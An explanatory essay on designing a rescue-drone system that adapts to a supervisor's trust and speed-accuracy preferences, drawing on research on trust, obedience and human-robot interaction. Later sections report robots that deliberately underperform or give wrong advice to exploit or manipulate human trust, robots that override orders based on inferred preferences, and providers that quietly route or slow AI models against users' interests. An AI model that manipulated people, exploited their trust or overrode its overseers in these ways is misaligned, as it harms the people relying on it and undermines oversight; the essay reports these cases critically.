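With the speed-focused supervisor, only 24 of the 500 trials needed a random walk. But these supervisors were ideal for a method that relies on similarity, because all supervisors of the same type had identical preferences. They also had no memory, whereas a real supervisor who has just watched four bad behaviours may interrupt the fifth sooner than that behaviour warrants, even though the robot has reset its score to zero.

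The method also stops at the first acceptable behaviour, which may be far from the best. In the version without stored cases, the speed-focused supervisor accepted speeds from 3.5 to 10 metres per second, with an average of 6.0, compared with 5.3 for speeds picked at random. A supervisor who values time highly could end up with a robot only just fast enough to avoid interruption.

Trial and error can, however, reveal problems that an engineer might not predict. When the robot tried to stay 0.9 metres from obstacles, its route passed through a narrow gap, where it slowed down and exceeded the 15-second limit. At 0.8 metres it fitted through easily, and at 1.0 metre it took a longer but easier route.

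### What a fall in trust leaves out

A supervisor who takes control of one of the search drones may think it is flying too slowly, or too fast to spot people, or may have noticed mud on the lens. All three reduce the trust score in the same way, but the first calls for more speed, the second for more accuracy and the third for a repair. Floyd and colleagues acknowledge that without direct feedback, the robot can't determine why the supervisor distrusts it or exactly what to change.

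A fixed response can therefore make the problem worse. Slowing down helps if the robot is making mistakes. But if the supervisor thinks the robot is too slow, slowing down will reduce trust further, and the low trust will then keep the robot slow. In the vehicle trial, Xu's program also treated each passenger's request for more speed as a gain in trust and each request for less as a loss, because speed requests and trust had been correlated in earlier tests. It would have recorded a gain in trust even if a passenger asked for more speed out of impatience.

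People can also intervene without losing trust. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) models reliance as depending on self-confidence as well as trust, so a supervisor who becomes better at flying may take over more often while trusting the drones as much as before. A supervisor may also intervene because their goal has changed. Floyd and colleagues designed their robot on the assumption that this is rare, which may not be true in a rescue.

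Missed casualties often go unnoticed. A drone system that changed its settings only to restore trust could therefore fly faster and send fewer alerts, missing more people as a result, even if the supervisor cares most about finding everyone.

Excessive trust produces no warning, and a system designed to gain trust as an end in itself would have no reason to correct it. Floyd and colleagues suggest that a robot could sometimes behave badly on purpose and tell the supervisor if they failed to interrupt. This might work in training, but it would be hard to justify in a real search.

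The drone system can make better use of falling trust by treating it as a signal to investigate. It could first check for faults such as a dirty lens, since cleaning the lens helps whatever the supervisor's λ is. It could then look at the supervisor's correction, because lowering a drone suggests a wish for accuracy and raising it suggests a wish for speed. If neither explains the problem, it could ask the supervisor one short question.

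### How late the signal arrives

Trust has inertia, meaning it changes gradually after the automation gets better or worse. Gao and Lee modelled this using data from 24 people who ran a simulated juice-pasteurising plant and could switch between automatic and manual control. At each step in their model, trust moves a fixed fraction of the way towards what the person currently believes about the automation's ability, with some random variation. The model explained 74% to 79% of the variation in people's reliance in the four experimental conditions.

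The same rule can describe a mismatch in preferences. Let the match be a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the drones' balance between speed and accuracy suits the supervisor. Suppose trust and the match both start at 0.9, and trust moves 20% of the way toward the match at each step. Several ground teams then become unavailable, so the supervisor wants fewer false alarms, and the match falls to 0.4.

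| Steps after the change | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.720 | 0.656 | 0.605 | 0.564 |

A system that adapts when trust falls below 0.6 reacts after five steps, while one that adapts below 0.75 reacts after two. If trust closed half the gap at each step, the fraction Gao and Lee used for their data, these delays would shrink to two steps and one step.

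The higher threshold also causes more false alarms. A problem that lasts only two to four steps, such as a gust of wind, would trigger it but not the lower one. Errors in the trust estimate cause further false alarms. The last row below assumes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.14, about the size of those in Xu's test.

| | Threshold of 0.6 | Threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
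| Delay if the match falls to 0.4 | 5 steps | 2 steps |
| Delay if the match falls to 0.65 | Never reacts | 5 steps |
| Chance that one estimate gives a false alarm when trust is 0.9 | 1.6% | 14% |

Hussein and colleagues point out that the right trust threshold depends on how quickly the situation changes. If ground teams come and go every few steps, the old balance between speed and accuracy may be right again by the time the system reacts. If a mismatch is moderate but lasting, the system needs the higher threshold, because trust may settle above the lower one without triggering a change.

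Inertia also makes it hard to judge how big a problem is. After one step in the example, trust has fallen by only 0.1, so a system that makes small changes after small losses would start with fine-tuning when it needed a wider search. Xu's later program checks for a drop from the highest trust in the last 15 seconds, which works even for people whose trust is always low. But it can miss a slow decline. If trust fell by 0.01 every three seconds, it would never be more than 0.05 below that recent peak but would drop from 0.9 to zero in four and a half minutes.

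The system faces the same delay when it judges a new setting. One step after a change, 80% of the supervisor's trust still comes from its level before the change, and after five steps about a third does. If the system judges too soon, it may reject a good setting because trust still reflects the old one. Trust may recover even more slowly if the supervisor has switched to manual control. In Gao and Lee's simulations, people who couldn't see how the automation was performing while it was off were slower to return to it after its performance recovered.

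### When adapting reduces trust

A system can also lose trust by adapting, because its behaviour becomes harder to predict. Some of Xu's participants said their trust had changed when the robot did something unpredictable. Consistent with this, participants in one of the experiments by Bhat and colleagues were less willing to rely on the adviser that adapted.

Unpredictability is especially harmful when the system responds to every loss of trust by changing again. Suppose the match is 0.9 and trust is 0.8, but a bad estimate makes the system change its settings unnecessarily. The new settings suit the supervisor just as well, but the surprise immediately lowers trust to 0.7. By the next step, trust has recovered only to 0.74. If the system changes whenever trust is below 0.75, it changes again and trust drops to 0.64. If this continues, trust sinks towards 0.4, although the settings have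 suited the supervisor throughout.

Hussein and colleagues note that trust lost through unpredictability may need a different response from trust lost through poor performance. When trust falls immediately after a change, the system could restore the previous setting or keep the new one for a while, instead of trying a third.

In this example, making the system wait two steps between changes would stop the loop, because trust would recover to 0.772, above the threshold, before a second change could occur. The drawback is a longer delay when the supervisor's preferences really have changed. Separate thresholds for starting and ending a response also help, and Xu's program uses them to keep the robot from constantly switching between normal and cautious driving. Xu's experiment did not compare faster and slower updates, but people trusted the mild slowdown more than the strong one, which is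 evidence for smaller changes.

Announcing each change would tell the supervisor that the new behaviour is deliberate. The drones' display might read, "Flying lower since 14:05, after your last two corrections," with a button to undo the change. Hussein and colleagues suggested such announcements but did not test them. Xu's experience supports the idea indirectly. People who walked beside a wheeled robot had no display showing how it would steer, so they had to let go of the controls to find out whether it had learned from them. Xu therefore advises showing what the robot would do even while a person is in control, but leaving out complex details of how it works, because these confused non-experts.

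A lock would let the supervisor fix one setting, such as the drones' altitude, while the system continues to adjust the others. None of these experiments tested a lock, though the high ratings for control over the weights in the small study by Forest and colleagues suggest that supervisors would welcome one. A lock keeps the settings the supervisor cares about most predictable, and it makes a later fall in trust easier to interpret, since a change in altitude can't have caused it. But the supervisor may forget about the lock when conditions change. The system could display the lock prominently and suggest a new altitude when fog comes in, without applying it.

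## When the system should not adopt the supervisor's weights

When the supervisor's λ is known, the system should normally use it. The rescue service put the supervisor in charge, and the supervisor must answer for a missed casualty or a late report. If the drones followed other weights, the supervisor would be accountable for someone else's choice. The supervisor also has information the system lacks, such as which ground teams are stuck or which building was full.

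A system that is uncertain about its objective has good reason to defer to its supervisor. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) studies a machine that a person can switch off, and argues that the machine is safer if it is uncertain about its own objective. An uncertain machine can treat an attempt to stop it as evidence that it is doing something wrong, while a machine that is certain can only treat the attempt as a mistake. This evidence is weaker when the person's judgement is poor.

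### Haste under stress

People in a hurry sometimes make choices that don't serve their own goals. *Participants’ Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Behavior in High-Stress Situations in Simulator Studies* (Usai, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a driving experiment in which 24 people played Tetris in a self-driving car until it asked them to take over. In one scenario, a broken-down vehicle blocked the middle lane of a motorway and dense traffic filled the left lane, so the driver had to stop or move right. Eight drivers had a display showing a red wall on the left and a green arrow on the right. Three of them still steered left and crashed, as did four of the seven drivers who had a similar handover without these cues.

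Two of the three drivers who went left acted almost immediately, which suggests that they gave up accuracy for speed. The third looked around first and still went left, so some drivers may have missed or misunderstood the cues. The display also switched off as soon as a driver took control, so the fastest drivers had the least time to see it.

In the other experiment, eight people collected objects in a virtual warehouse under time pressure. If they left a marked path, their view pulsed red and an alarm beeped. They spent about as long off the path with these warnings (18.6 seconds on average) as without them (19.9 seconds). Nobody had explained the warnings, and only three people recognised them and chose to stay on the path. Another understood the beeping but ignored it to save time.

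Usai and colleagues describe these as individual observations, so they don't show how common such haste is, but they illustrate how inference can go wrong. A system that inferred preferences directly from the drivers' actions would conclude that they put an enormous value on saving a second, although presumably none of them would have accepted a crash in exchange.

A drone system could therefore keep the λ from a calm briefing when the supervisor suddenly starts approving alerts in half the usual time. But the supervisor may be right to hurry, for example because an aftershock is likely. Usai and colleagues suggest hints, stronger warnings or training afterwards, and leave open how much unsafe haste people should tolerate for the sake of freedom. Hints and training have the advantage of still letting a supervisor hurry for a good reason.

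### When an estimate beats an order

A system could go further and disobey an order that seems to conflict with what the supervisor wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that estimates the person's preferences from past orders and acts on the estimate. The person and the robot share a goal that only the person knows, but the person sometimes gives the wrong order. Milli and colleagues proved that if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best estimating robot does at least as well on average as the obedient one. It does better unless the person always gives the best order, and all of its advantage comes from the orders it disobeys.

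Suppose the supervisor's λ is 1 point per minute. The 12-minute search with 84% accuracy is then worth two points more than the 20-minute search with 90%. With a rationality coefficient of 0.5, the supervisor orders the faster search 73% of the time. A system using the correct λ would always choose the faster search, gaining two points in the other 27% of cases, or about half a point per block on average.

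This gain can disappear if the model leaves out something that matters. Suppose the supervisor knows that some blocks were crowded and gives accuracy in those blocks triple weight. The slower search is then better by ten points in a crowded block, and the supervisor orders it there more than 99% of the time. A system whose model omits crowding overrides the order and loses ten points. If more than about one block in twenty was crowded, that system would do worse overall than one that always obeyed.

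In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked relevant factors could do worse than obedient robots. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors still did better than obedient ones, and disobeyed less often than they would have with the correct model. An engineer who is unsure what the supervisor cares about should therefore include too many factors rather than too few.

Milli and colleagues also tested a trial period, in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks its model against them. An estimate fitted to a single order should nearly always recommend that same order. If it often recommends something else, the model is probably missing a factor, and the robot continues to obey. This check improved the robot's performance when factors were missing and made no difference otherwise. In the drone search, an order for a slower and less accurate search would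 be a warning of this kind, because no sensible λ explains it. The supervisor may have made a mistake or may have a reason that the model can't represent.

The proof assumes that the person's mistakes are random. If a supervisor is hasty all afternoon, or consistently too cautious, as many people in the reward-rate experiments were, the robot would learn this repeated mistake as a preference. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience. The drones should therefore carry out explicit orders and use the estimate of λ only where the supervisor has given no order.

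### Guiding the supervisor to a better method

Sometimes the system has a better way to achieve what the supervisor wants. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017), 51 people used a joystick to guide a robot arm that cleared two bottles from a table. Each person said which bottle they wanted to move first, and the experimenters then made the other one the better choice.

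The robot always helped with the person's choice in one group and always went for the better bottle in another. In the third, it estimated each person's adaptability, or how likely they were to switch goals after seeing where the robot was heading. It kept going towards the better bottle with adaptable people and gave way to stubborn ones. Its reward was 11 for the better bottle and 10 for the other, minus 0.32 for each step of open disagreement, so more than three steps of disagreement cancelled the one-point gain from the better bottle.

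With the adaptive robot, nine of 16 people chose the better bottle in the last of three trials. With the robot that always complied, 15 of 17 kept to their original choice throughout. Trust in the adaptive robot averaged 3.94 out of 5, not significantly lower than trust in the robot that always complied and significantly higher than trust in the robot that ignored people's choices.

With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a real loss of trust. The bottles also stood symmetrically on the table, so people probably had little reason to care which went first. A supervisor with strong views about how to search a collapsed school might react differently.

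How the drone system should respond to a disagreement depends on whether it is about methods or values. If the supervisor picks an altitude inside the frontier, the system can recommend a better one without an estimate of λ. If the altitude is on the frontier, the system has no reason to push the supervisor towards any particular altitude. Even when the system can identify a better altitude, it should explain its recommendation. Nikolaidis and colleagues warned participants in the two groups with adapting robots that the robot might not follow their inputs. Without such a warning, a drone that moves away from the chosen altitude could look faulty.

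### When other people bear the costs

The supervisor's choice between speed and accuracy also affects other people. In a search for survivors, a missed detection harms the person under the rubble, and a false alarm wastes a ground team's time. The provider of an AI assistant pays for the computing, and the balance that costs the provider least may be bad for the user.

Mahmood (2026), in *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, analysed this conflict with a mathematical model. A provider sends each task to either a standard model or a slower reasoning model. If the answer is wrong, the user can try again or give up. The user's net value per attempt is

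net value = V × p − t

where V is the value of a correct answer, p is the probability of success and t is the cost of the delay, all in money except p. If the net value is positive, it is worth trying again after a failure. A user who keeps trying needs 1/p attempts on average, so they end up with V − t/p, and the provider pays c/p, where c is the computing cost of one attempt.

The table uses invented numbers, with V = $1.

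| | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success per attempt | 50% | 90% |
| Cost of delay to the user per attempt | $0.30 | $0.36 |
| Computing cost per attempt | $0.10 | $0.27 |
| User's net value per attempt | $0.20 | $0.54 |
| User's total value if they keep trying | $0.40 | $0.60 |
| Provider's total cost if they keep trying | $0.20 | $0.30 |

Using the standard model saves the provider ten cents but loses the user twenty cents. The standard model fails more often, so it takes the user more time overall. A router that minimised the provider's costs would select the standard model even if it had estimated the user's preferences perfectly.

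The provider can also gain by making a model slower. Suppose it delays the standard model's answers until each attempt costs the user slightly more than $0.50. The net value is now negative, so the user gives up after one failure. The provider pays $0.10 for the single attempt and has a 50% chance of incurring a penalty P for the business it may lose when a user gives up. If P is $0.10, the provider's expected cost falls from $0.20 to $0.15, while the user's expected value falls from $0.40 to just below zero. If P is $0.30, the provider's expected cost rises to $0.25, so the delay doesn't save it money. In general, Mahmood shows that slowing the models can save the provider money when P is no greater than the lower of their two costs per success, here $0.20.

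The theoretical model assumes that users know how the router works and how often each model succeeds, and that repeated attempts are independent. It shows what a provider could gain, but it doesn't show that any provider does this.

Providers that charge for computing have the opposite incentive. In *Test-Time Compute Games*, Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) give the example of a provider that can answer with 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or 90% accuracy at a cost of $1, and charges 25% above cost. A user who values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02 gets $1.09 of value, after paying, from the cheaper answer and $0.55 from the more accurate one. The provider earns about $0.06 from the cheaper answer and $0.25 from the more accurate one. If its only rival offers the user less value than either answer, the provider can use the expensive mode without losing the user.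 In experiments with several open models, such a market was up to 19% inefficient. According to *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026), users typically can't check whether the extra computing was necessary.

A provider may reasonably limit what it spends on each user, but it should state the limit or charge for the slower model instead of using a router to pick the cheapest option and presenting it as the best. Mahmood suggests that providers offer guarantees and let users choose the model, as many ChatGPT subscribers now do. Users can also cancel their subscriptions, which can make slowing a model unprofitable. Casualties under the rubble can't choose another drone operator, so someone else has to protect their interests, for example by setting a minimum accuracy.

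### When trust becomes the target

A machine can exploit a person's trust if its objective differs from theirs. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) gives the example of a person and a robot setting a table, where each would rather the other carried the plates. The robot can carry two at a time but brings only one. A trusting person concludes that carrying is hard for it and fetches the next two. In the paper's calculation, this raises the robot's reward from 2.4 to 2.8 and lowers the person's from 4 to 2. A robot that adopted the person's weights would have no reason to do this.

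Shared weights don't always prevent manipulation. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* simulates a person and a robot who search 15 sites and place the same weights on health and time. The robot advises the person whether to wear heavy protective gear. The person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust and otherwise does the opposite.

At a site with a 6% chance of a threat, the expected loss in health and time is about 12 without the gear and 51 with it. Suppose trust is 0.3. If the robot honestly advises against the gear, the person will probably wear it, and the expected loss is 39. If the robot recommends the gear, the person will probably leave it off, and the expected loss is 24, so the bad advice gives a better result. The bad advice also turns out wrong 94% of the time, which lowers trust further and makes the next piece of bad advice more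 effective.

Guo, Shi and Yang's first remedy gives the robot a bonus when its advice turns out right and so raises trust. The bonus is worth about 30 at the first site and almost nothing at the last. With this bonus, the robot gives honest advice in most cases while several sites remain, but may still manipulate the person at the end.

This honesty worsened mission results when trust started low. With an accurate robot and an initial trust of 0.33, the bonus raised the average cost of a mission from 768 to 833 and final trust from 0.22 to 0.35. With an initial trust of 0.67, the average cost hardly changed. But when simulated people ignored advice they distrusted instead of doing the opposite, the bonus lowered the cost from 809 to 763. In these simulations, which involved no real people, manipulation thus helped only if the robot had correctly predicted how people would react to bad advice.

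In *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) limit how much performance a robot will give up to gain trust. They assign a score to every level of trust, and after each site the robot receives a bonus equal to the change in that score. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the intermediate scores cancel out over the mission, and the total bonus depends only on where trust starts and ends. The robot would accept worse performance only for a larger total bonus, so if the scores of all possible final trust levels differ by at most 30, it can never gain by giving up more than 30 points of performance. Their version also allows later rewards to be discounted.

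Trust is earned when it rests on performance the supervisor can check, and becomes over-trust when it exceeds what that performance justifies. Both bonuses favour earned trust because they reward the robot for being right. But they reward it for being right in hindsight, so a sensible precaution can count as a mistake when no threat is found, as in the search for gunmen.

The 2023 method can also aim for a chosen level of trust instead of the highest possible one. If the drones' alerts are right 80% of the time, the target might be 0.8. Guo and colleagues simulated only the version that raises trust. In their model, trust falls only after wrong advice, so a robot that is trusted more than the target could get its bonus by giving wrong advice on purpose. A drone system should instead show the supervisor its real mistakes, including casualties that ground teams found in blocks the drones had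 marked as clear. If the supervisor still trusts the drones after seeing this record, that trust is probably justified.

### Limits on reweighting

The rescue service can let the drones adapt while limiting how far they go. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Limit | Example | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy floor | At least 90% accuracy | Fast searches that miss too much | May be unreachable in fog |
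| Bounded weights | λ between 0.3 and 1 point per minute | Extreme settings after a bad estimate | Doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy |
| Separate authority | The service sets limits and the supervisor chooses within them | One person's haste overriding everyone else's interests | The limits may not suit the scene |
| Confirmation | The system asks before making a large change | Sudden changes the supervisor didn't want | A hurried supervisor may agree without reading |

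Bounds on λ can't replace an accuracy floor. In the earlier fog example, the best accuracy fell from 88% to 66% even though λ stayed the same, so any bound that allowed the first result would also have allowed the second. A floor would have prevented the drop, but the search would have taken much longer. If the drones can't reach the floor, they should report the block as unsearched, not as clear.

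A floor also requires a decision about what counts as proof that a setting meets it. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) presents a platform where a user sets a minimum quality and the platform gradually learns which AI provider meets it at the lowest cost. To avoid excluding good providers too early, the platform adds a margin for uncertainty to each one's measured quality. With three providers and a 5% allowance for error, the margin after 100 answers is about 28 percentage points, so a provider that had been right 65% of the time would still pass a 90% floor. This is sensible for coding tasks with automatic tests. For casualties, the margin should be subtracted instead, so that a setting qualifies only once tests on images with known answers show that it meets the floor.

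*Personalisation within bounds* (2023) proposes dividing authority over language models into levels. Providers would have to block responses that are very likely to be illegal, and they or the companies that build applications could add further rules. Users would then set their preferences within those limits, and no level could override a higher one. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar ranking of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) expects a model to obey users and developers except in specified categories, such as harmful instructions.

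In a rescue, the service could set the accuracy floor and the range of λ, and the supervisor could choose any value within that range. The system's estimate would rank below both. This also makes accountability clearer, because the service answers for the limits and the supervisor for the choice within them. When an order conflicts with a limit, the system should report which limit and who can lift it, since the person who set it may not have foreseen the situation.

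The system should decide whether to ask for confirmation based on the effect of a change in w, not its size. With only two modes, a tiny change in w can switch the drones' mode, while a large one can have no effect. The prompt should state the consequences, such as "Finish six minutes sooner, but miss about two more casualties in every hundred?" The drivers who steered through a red wall suggest that even an obvious prompt won't always stop someone under stress. The prompts should therefore be rare, and if the supervisor doesn't answer, the drones should keep their current settings.
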